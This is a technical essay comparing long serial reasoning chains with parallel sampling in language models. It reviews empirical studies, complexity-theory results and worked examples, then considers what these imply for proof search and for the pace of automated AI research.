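The debate over long chains began with attempts to reproduce OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model whose scores rose as it thought for longer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples and controlled how long it thought with budget forcing. This technique shortens a chain by inserting the marker that ends the thinking, and lengthens it by suppressing that marker and adding the word "Wait". Budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and too many could send the model into a loop.

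Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that sequential thinking is more effective than parallel sampling, because voting among up to 64 answers did not match their model's performance. But those answers came from the model before its extra training, so the comparison mixes the benefit of longer chains with the benefit of training.

Wu later tested the parts of the technique separately and found that most of the apparent improvement came from limiting the chain's length. A low limit makes the model answer some problems too early, and raising the limit lets it solve them again. After the fourth "Wait", the s1 model's score rose and fell as the model switched between answers to the same problem.

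*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and found that, at the same token budget, majority voting over separate chains was clearly more accurate than forcing one chain to continue. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, with an average of 385 thinking tokens. When it was forced to think longer, its score rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. A majority vote over separate chains scored about 92% with a total of 16,000 tokens, enough for roughly 40 chains of normal length.

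Ghosal and colleagues blame the decline on a growing spread of answers. In their simplified model, the answers and the rewards for them form two bell curves along a line, with centres a distance δ apart. If v is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

exp(−δ² / 2v) / √(2πv).

It rises with v until v = δ² and then falls. If a model's usual answer is wrong, a wider spread helps at first because some answers land near the right one by chance, but eventually most land too far away. The measured spread grew with forced thinking. But answers to a mathematics problem do not lie on such a line, so the formula illustrates the explanation without proving it.

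In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) forced several open models through 40 more rounds of revision on 90 AIME problems and compared this with drawing ten separate samples. Revision corrected fewer than 10% of wrong answers. R1-Distill-32B, one of the stronger models, kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time. Two weaker models became steadily less accurate, while the others improved at first and then fluctuated. For the same number of tokens, separate samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, much more than revision did.

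In their samples, correct solutions were also shorter on average than wrong solutions to the same problem. This is weak evidence against long chains, because a bad start may lead a model to write more, and stopping it sooner would not make its answer right.

*Scaling over Scaling* (2025) reports a similar result on the 2024 AIME, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% with 32 parallel samples and 30.0% with sequential thinking at the same budget.

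*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found the opposite. It gave five open models 3, 6 or 9 steps of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the sequential version, each step continued from the earlier reasoning, while in the parallel version each was a separate attempt. The sequential version scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six linked steps and 30.0% with a vote among six separate attempts.

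### Why the studies disagree

| Study and test | Shared budget | How separate attempts gave an answer | Longer sequence | Separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 60 problems | Up to 524,288 tokens | Choice by the same model | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Ghosal and colleagues, R1-Distill 1.5B, GSM8K | About 16,000 tokens | Majority vote | 70.3% | About 92% |
| Sharma and Chopra, Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 24,576 tokens | Majority vote | 76.7% | 30.0% |
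| Sinha and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B, running totals | Tokens used by written reasoning | Majority vote | Much higher | Slightly above direct answers |

Much of the conflict probably comes from the length of the short chains. An attempt of 4,096 tokens may end before the model has finished an AIME problem. Zeng and colleagues found that limits below about 16,000 tokens noticeably lowered their models' AIME scores. In Sharma and Chopra's test, a linked run could continue unfinished work, but a separate attempt had to start over with the same small limit. Ghosal and colleagues' short chains were already complete solutions to easy problems, so extra tokens could do little to improve them.

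Suppose f(n) is the chance that a chain of n tokens solves a problem, and a perfect verifier recognises any correct answer. One chain with the whole budget B beats N separate chains only if

f(B) > 1 − (1 − f(B/N))ᴺ.

If four short chains each succeed 20% of the time, at least one succeeds 59% of the time, so a long chain has to be about three times as reliable as a single short one to win. If each short chain succeeds only 2% of the time, the long chain has to succeed only about 8% of the time. Long chains are therefore most likely to win on problems that short chains almost never solve.

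If the final answer is chosen by vote, and the correct answer appears in 20% of attempts while one wrong answer appears in 30%, adding attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A verifier that recognises the correct answer would find it among 20 attempts 99% of the time. Rance and colleagues measured coverage, which shows what separate attempts could achieve with such a verifier, whereas ordinary accuracy shows what they achieve without one.

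Whether the model extended the chain on its own also matters. Adding "Wait" makes a model continue past the point where it has learned to stop, whereas a model that writes a long chain unprompted usually still has part of the problem to work out. Wu contrasts s1 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose chains grew longer during reinforcement learning while its scores improved.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) sampled eight open models and compared naturally short and long chains that the same model wrote for the same problem. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B's long chains were right 45% of the time and its short ones 22%, but DeepSeek-R1's long chains were right 48% of the time and its short ones 61%. On easy problems, short chains did better for all eight models.

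Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to training. R1 was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises long and short chains unevenly, whereas Qwen3 was trained with a later method that is more stable over long chains. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because R1-32B, which was trained on R1's output, fell into the group that benefits from long chains on hard problems, though by only one point. Like Zeng and colleagues' comparison, this one sorts chains after they are generated instead of setting their length in advance.

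The type of task also matters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports flat returns from longer thinking on factual questions, since a model cannot reason its way to a fact it never learned. Keeping a running total is at the other extreme, because each step needs the result of the one before. Mathematics includes both kinds of work, since a model may need an idea that any of several attempts could find and then a long calculation in which every line depends on the last.

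### How far the results reach into long proofs

All of these budgets are small compared with an olympiad session. At 100 tokens a second, Ghosal and colleagues' largest budget lasts less than three minutes. Yang and colleagues allowed more than half a million tokens, but their models used far fewer. Critique and revision with DeepSeek's model cost $0.096, which pays for at most 80,000 tokens at the listed price of $1.20 per million output tokens. That is 13 minutes of writing at 100 tokens a second. A chain that ran for a full session, even at 50 tokens a second, would have ten times as many tokens.

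Most of the models were also small or had learned to write fairly short chains. *ParaThinker* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained nothing from extending a single chain beyond 32,000 tokens, but kept improving with merged parallel threads. NVIDIA's olympiad models wrote about 200,000 tokens in an average first attempt, so we can't infer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model the length at which a laboratory's best model would stop improving.

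Voting, the way of combining separate attempts that takes the least compute, also doesn't work for proofs. Each extra attempt has to be checked, and checking took about nine tenths of all tokens in the estimate for DeepSeekMath-V2's search. A comparison that counted the compute used for checking would favour large numbers of short attempts less than the AIME results do, unless Lean did the checking.

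The closest test on research mathematics is h1's comparison of longer attempts with repeated ones on five Erdős problems, but its long attempts contained many compactions.

The missing experiment would be hard for outsiders to run. It would give a model 800,000 tokens per problem, either in one chain or in eight chains of 100,000, and use a reliable checker to grade the proofs. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, the output would cost about $32 per problem for each arrangement. But a model normally stops when it has an answer or gives up, and forcing it to continue would cause the same problems as appending "Wait". A fair test needs a model that has learned to use 800,000 tokens in one chain, and no developer has publicly said it has trained one.

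## What does each structure imply for the returns to serial depth?

The problem, as well as the run, determines whether a longer chain brings gains that extra threads cannot. The theory of parallel algorithms gives a limit on how fast a given run can finish. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, gives reasons to think that some problems require long sequences of dependent steps. Mathematics probably contains such problems, but the complexity theorems rest on assumptions that proof search only partly meets.

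### The shortest possible time

Let W be the work of a run, D its serial depth and P the number of chains that the hardware can run at once at full speed. If writing one token takes one unit of time, the shortest possible time T satisfies

max(D, W/P) ≤ T ≤ D + W/P.

P chains together write at most P tokens per unit of time, so a run of W tokens takes at least W/P units. The D tokens on the longest dependent path have to be written one after another, so the run also takes at least D units. Chen (2025), in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, an MIT lecture, proves an upper limit of W/P + D for any schedule that never leaves a processor idle while there is work it could do. When all P chains are busy, they write P tokens per unit of time, which can happen for at most W/P units. When a chain is idle, the others are already writing every token that is ready, so the longest remaining path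 gets one token shorter, which can happen at most D times.

The ratio W/D is the largest possible speed-up over a single chain. For an unbroken chain it is 1, so extra hardware doesn't help. In the earlier example of eight threads merged over three rounds, work was 724,000 tokens and depth was 94,000, which gives a ratio of 7.7. At 100 tokens a second, that run would take 30 to 46 minutes on hardware for four chains and 16 to 31 minutes on hardware for eight, and it would still take at least 16 minutes on hardware for a thousand.

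These limits apply to a run whose dependencies are already fixed. A different method might solve the same problem with less depth.

### Problems that need long chains

Current language models are mostly transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare transformers with circuits of logic gates, where a circuit's depth is the longest path through its gates. A transformer that answers at once, using numbers of fixed precision, can solve only problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve. If it first writes T tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In effect, each token can record the output of one gate for use in later steps.

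According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain adds power on sequential problems if its length grows in proportion to the input, but adds little if it grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form. The other three were composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. A few layers were enough for these tasks when the models used a chain, but without one they needed a great many layers or failed.

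Liu and colleagues use a broader definition. They call a problem parallel if circuits of moderate width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length, and inherently serial otherwise. They assume, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems with efficient algorithms are inherently serial. To argue that mathematics is serial, they start with primary-school word problems. Solving one means working through a graph of arithmetic operations, which resembles a problem among the hardest to parallelise. They infer that harder mathematics is serial too, but this is an argument by analogy.

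Running a model for many steps doesn't guarantee more serial computation. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model with a constant-depth network gains only a constant amount of serial computation, even with unlimited steps. The proof covers answers of fixed size, so it doesn't settle what such models can do when they generate ever longer texts.

### One long chain against exponentially many short ones

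The theorems about chains compare a model that writes out its reasoning with one that answers at once. In an hours-long run, even the short threads contain thousands of tokens, so the relevant comparison is between long and short chains. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using a graph problem. The graph has two separate parts, and the model has to decide which of two end points is connected to a starting point.

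Their most general theorem says that if chains stay the same length while the network grows, a majority vote among them does hardly better than a coin flip, even if the number of chains grows as any fixed power of the network's size. A single chain whose length grows with the network always succeeds. The proof assumes that circuits of constant depth cannot solve every problem that a computer can solve with very little memory.

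A second theorem gives exact numbers, but it relies on a simplified model of reasoning. The search can look only at the neighbours of points it has already reached. The network is a row of d intersections. A short path of l steps and a long path of 2l steps connect each intersection to the next, and nothing shows in advance which is which. For any δ between 0 and 1,

- some search with (1 + δ) · 2ld steps succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−dδ²/2);
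- no search with (1 − δ) · 1.5ld steps or fewer succeeds with probability above 1/2 + exp(−3dδ²/4).

With d = 500 and δ = 0.2, the shortest route to the end has 500l steps. A search with 600l steps beats a coin flip by at most 0.00003 percentage points, because to do better it would have to guess the short path far more often than chance allows. A search with 1,200l steps succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. A majority vote among 600l-step searches would need at least about 500 billion of them to be right two times in three.

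Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in small models trained on networks of this kind with added dead ends. On networks of depth five, a model trained to write only the shortest route never produced a valid one, while a model trained on full searches, including wrong turns and backtracking, always did. Three general reasoning models with 32 billion parameters needed about a thousand tokens before they did better than chance, and voting helped only after that point. Once chains were long enough, lengthening them further brought diminishing returns, and adding threads became the more efficient way to improve.

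### Does proof search meet the assumptions?

Proof search resembles the network problem in that it often takes many steps to find out whether an approach works, and a thread that stops too early yields no useful information. The network problem's other assumptions fit proof search less well.

The theorems apply only when the short chains never share what they find. In the network of intersections, a short note naming the last intersection reached would let the next chain continue from there. The results therefore support serial depth, but not the need for an unbroken chain, since a compacted chain could do as well.

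Chains that cooperate could avoid most of the depth. Many threads could first list all pairs of points up to two steps apart, then combine these into pairs up to four steps apart, and keep doubling the distance. Ten rounds would cover a route of 1,000 steps, so the network problem is parallel by Liu and colleagues' definition. The proof in *Let Me Think!* shows that separate attempts are weak, but it doesn't show that the problem needs a long line of reasoning.

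The simplified model also assumes a search without hints, whereas a trained mathematician or language model often has some sense of which approach is promising. Either can also guess an intermediate statement (a lemma) and work on both halves of the proof at once.

Another difference is the amount of search. Liu and colleagues exclude problems with no efficient algorithm from the main scope of their hypothesis, because these problems take exponential computation, and the amount matters more than the order in which it is done. Finding a proof of limited length is probably such a problem. A program can check a proposed proof quickly, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Many checkers could also work on a finished proof at once, because checking each line requires only the statements of earlier lines.

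Serial depth helps proof search by letting a model learn from each step before choosing the next. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and each has 10 plausible options. Threads that guess all 20 steps before checking anything face 10²⁰ combinations, while a chain that can tell after each step whether it chose correctly needs at most 200 tries. In open research a model rarely gets such clear feedback, so the number of tries a chain needs falls somewhere between these two figures.

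The general theorem covers problems that grow without limit while the short chains stay the same length, so we can't use it to determine whether 100,000 tokens are enough for a particular open problem.

### When merging threads reduces depth

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each hold one part of a long input and exchange messages. Whether adding agents reduces depth depends on the task.

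More agents help with a long series of operations that can be grouped in any way. With N operations and w agents, depth falls from about N to about N/w + log w. For 1,000 operations, ten agents can each combine a hundred, then join their results in four rounds, which takes roughly 104 steps. The running totals that Sinha and colleagues used are such a task. Voting did little there because every sample tried to add the whole list, but ten threads could each have added a tenth of it.

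Adding agents does not reduce depth when each question depends on the previous answer. To find the friend of someone's boss, an agent first has to learn who the boss is. In the worst case, k such look-ups take about k rounds, no matter how many agents work on them.

Mathematics contains both kinds of task. A proof by cases divides well among threads, while a construction in which each estimate determines the next parameter is more like the look-ups.

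Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that one agent can do the work of any team while writing the same total number of tokens, up to a constant factor. A single chain that writes ten times as fast can therefore do roughly what ten chains can do together, provided its context window is large enough. The reverse isn't true, because ten chains cannot speed up a series of look-ups. These theorems use a simplified form of attention and assume that each agent sees a different part of the input, whereas in proof search every thread can usually read the whole problem.

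### Two worked examples

Suppose a thread proves a theorem with probability 2%. The chance that at least one of 100 independent threads succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Now suppose the model needs 60,000 tokens in sequence to find the proof, but each thread stops at 30,000. Every thread then fails, whether there are 100 or a million. The 100 threads use 3 million tokens, which is enough for 50 threads of 60,000. If each of those independently succeeds 2% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Adding threads therefore helps only once each thread is long enough to find the proof, but from then on it can provide most of the gain.

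The second example has a proof that needs five lemmas. An attempt at any one lemma takes 20,000 tokens and succeeds with probability 0.2. A thread that attempts all five once succeeds with probability

0.2⁵ = 1/3,125,

so it takes 3,125 whole attempts on average, or about 312 million tokens. If a verifier instead saves each lemma as soon as one attempt succeeds, each lemma needs five attempts on average. That makes 25 lemma attempts, or 500,000 tokens, which is 625 times fewer.

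The saving comes from keeping partial results. Unbroken, compacted and merged runs can all do this, as long as the proved lemmas remain available to later reasoning. An unbroken chain that makes all 25 attempts has a measured depth of 500,000 tokens. But if the failed attempts contributed nothing to later ones, the proof depended on only the five successful attempts, or 100,000 tokens.

With a verifier, parallel threads can also shorten the wait. Suppose each of the five lemmas depends on the one before, and 20 threads attempt the current lemma at once. The probability that every lemma is proved in its first round is 94%. At 100 tokens a second, the five rounds take 17 minutes, while making one attempt at a time takes 83 minutes on average. A thousand threads per lemma would still need 17 minutes. If the lemmas are independent and the system can state them all at the start, 100 threads could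 finish in little more than three minutes.

The verifier has to be reliable. If it wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, only 83% of the saved lemmas are correct, and all five are correct 40% of the time. Checking proofs in Lean nearly removes this problem, but using a language model as the verifier does not.

### What a gain from more hours shows

Developers often report that a system solves more problems when it works for longer. Whether this is evidence of returns to serial depth depends on whether the system spent the extra hours extending one chain or starting new ones.

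| Structure | What more hours add | What a higher success rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken chain | A longer dependent path, and often new attempts within it | Longer reasoning may have helped, but so may a second try inside the same chain |
| Compacted chain | A longer path through summaries | Later work may have built on what the summaries kept, or the model may have started afresh |
| Merged threads | More rounds, with more work in each | Depth or extra work helped; only a run with more threads and no extra rounds can separate them |
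| Separate threads of fixed length | More attempts | Nothing about depth |
| Separate threads that each run longer | A longer path in every thread | The same as for an unbroken chain |

Success rates alone can sometimes rule out mere repetition. If one-hour runs solve a share q of the problems, independent repetition for h hours can solve at most

1 − (1 − q)ʰ.

With q = 20%, the limit is 36% after two hours and 59% after four. If four-hour runs solved 80%, repetition could not explain the result. The limit holds even when some problems are much harder than others, because such differences only make repetition less effective. If a result is above the limit, the system may have reasoned further, kept partial results or spent the extra time choosing better among its answers. A result below the limit is compatible with repetition but doesn't rule out a benefit from depth.

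### Brown's view and the evidence for breadth

In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford University, Brown calls chains of thought "inherently serial" and warns that latency, the wait for an answer, eventually becomes a bottleneck. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of a billion tokens would take 116 days.

Brown also says that OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the olympiad model for hours, while models inside scaffolds now work for days or weeks. A scaffold is a program that calls a model repeatedly and manages its context, tools and threads.

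He says best-of-N sampling and voting have lower latency but use compute less efficiently. He cites Google's Minerva model to show that voting levels off. Voting raised its score on a set of competition problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. He contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Wu also used as an example, but that model's training changed more than the length of its answers.

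The example of the five lemmas supports his claim about efficiency, because separate attempts waste computation when each has to find the same partial results. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which longer chains consistently beat majority voting at the same token budget on four mathematics tests. The model in that experiment had learned to control the length of its reasoning, unlike the models in many of the matched-budget experiments that favoured separate chains.

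Other evidence favours breadth. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares chains from the same model on the same question. Across almost all models and mathematics tests, choosing the shortest chain instead of a random one raised average accuracy by 2.2% to 15.7%. Choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4% to 18.8%. A bad start may explain the extra length, as in Zeng and colleagues' similar comparison, but the result is still a reason to start several threads instead of waiting for one that has gone off track.

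Wunderlich et al. (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compared three ways of using several threads on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. At equal compute, debate between threads beat majority voting by 1.3 percentage points, and merging the threads' answers over several rounds beat it by 2.7. Voting also stopped improving sooner, which agrees with Brown. But merging was most efficient when there were more parallel threads than rounds of merging. The test has short answers, and long proofs may need a different balance of threads and rounds.

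Brown objects to best-of-N, but not to all parallel work. In the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown credits longer chains, scaffolds and multi-agent methods with raising performance. The Stanford lecture ends with a prediction of billions of persistent agents that specialise and share knowledge.

### Copies and speed in automated research

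The same distinction matters for forecasts of AI systems that do research, including research on AI itself. More chips can run more copies of a model. Faster generation makes each copy think more quickly. Economists' models of research usually include a penalty for effort in parallel, since researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's results or wait for them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes the rate of progress in AI algorithms as

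θ · Aᵠ · F(K, L)^λ,

where A is the current quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find. F combines research compute K with cognitive labour L, and λ is the parallel penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the total research effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the effort.

Forecasters have used values of λ such as 0.4 and 0.7 for AI research, although there is little evidence for any particular value. The table shows how much each change would multiply progress if nothing else, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, limited it. The figures include the penalty for copies but not for speed, because a faster researcher does not have to coordinate with anyone new.

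| Change | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times as many copies | 3.9 times | 11 times |
| 10,000 times as many copies | 40 times | 630 times |
| 30 times the speed | 30 times | 30 times |

On these assumptions, a fast mode that writes 2.5 times as quickly, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, is worth about ten copies at λ = 0.4 and nearly four at λ = 0.7.

Experiments can limit the gains from both running more copies and thinking faster. In a scenario from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company, and each thinks 30 times as fast. Cognitive labour grows 900-fold, but the compute for experiments stays the same. Forethought's median estimate is that software progress would be eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. If a researcher spends a fifth of their time waiting for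 experiments that don't get faster, thinking 30 times as fast makes the whole project only 4.4 times as fast. Pure mathematics has fewer experiments to wait for, so faster generation should shorten a mathematical run almost in proportion.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a fixed exponent still overstates the benefit of adding copies. Any λ above zero implies that enough researchers could produce progress at any speed, but no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. The time bound gives a similar ceiling for a single mathematical run, since hardware for more than W/D chains adds little speed.

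The ceiling can rise as tools for dividing and combining work improve. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of such tools and distinguishes three cases. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, they never limit progress. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, automated research still accelerates, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

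Efficiency gains mostly allow more copies of a model to run at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these gains to population growth among AI researchers, because the same chips can then run more researchers. In the time bound, halving the computation per token can double P without making each chain write faster. Finishing the longest path sooner requires lower latency, for example from faster chips or better speculative decoding. Liu and colleagues point to processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, which keep data close to where the chip uses it.

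More copies are useful when a laboratory has thousands of separate problems, when a proof divides into lemmas that threads can attempt independently, or when each attempt is long enough to succeed but rarely does. They help little when every step needs the result of the last. A laboratory with a deadline then has to generate tokens faster or find a less serial route to the proof. At 1,000 tokens a second instead of 100, a chain can be ten times as long by the deadline, however many copies are running.

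Trammell suggests measuring the limits of parallel research directly by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The point where additional agents mostly duplicate work would provide an estimate of the ceiling. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they change that ceiling.
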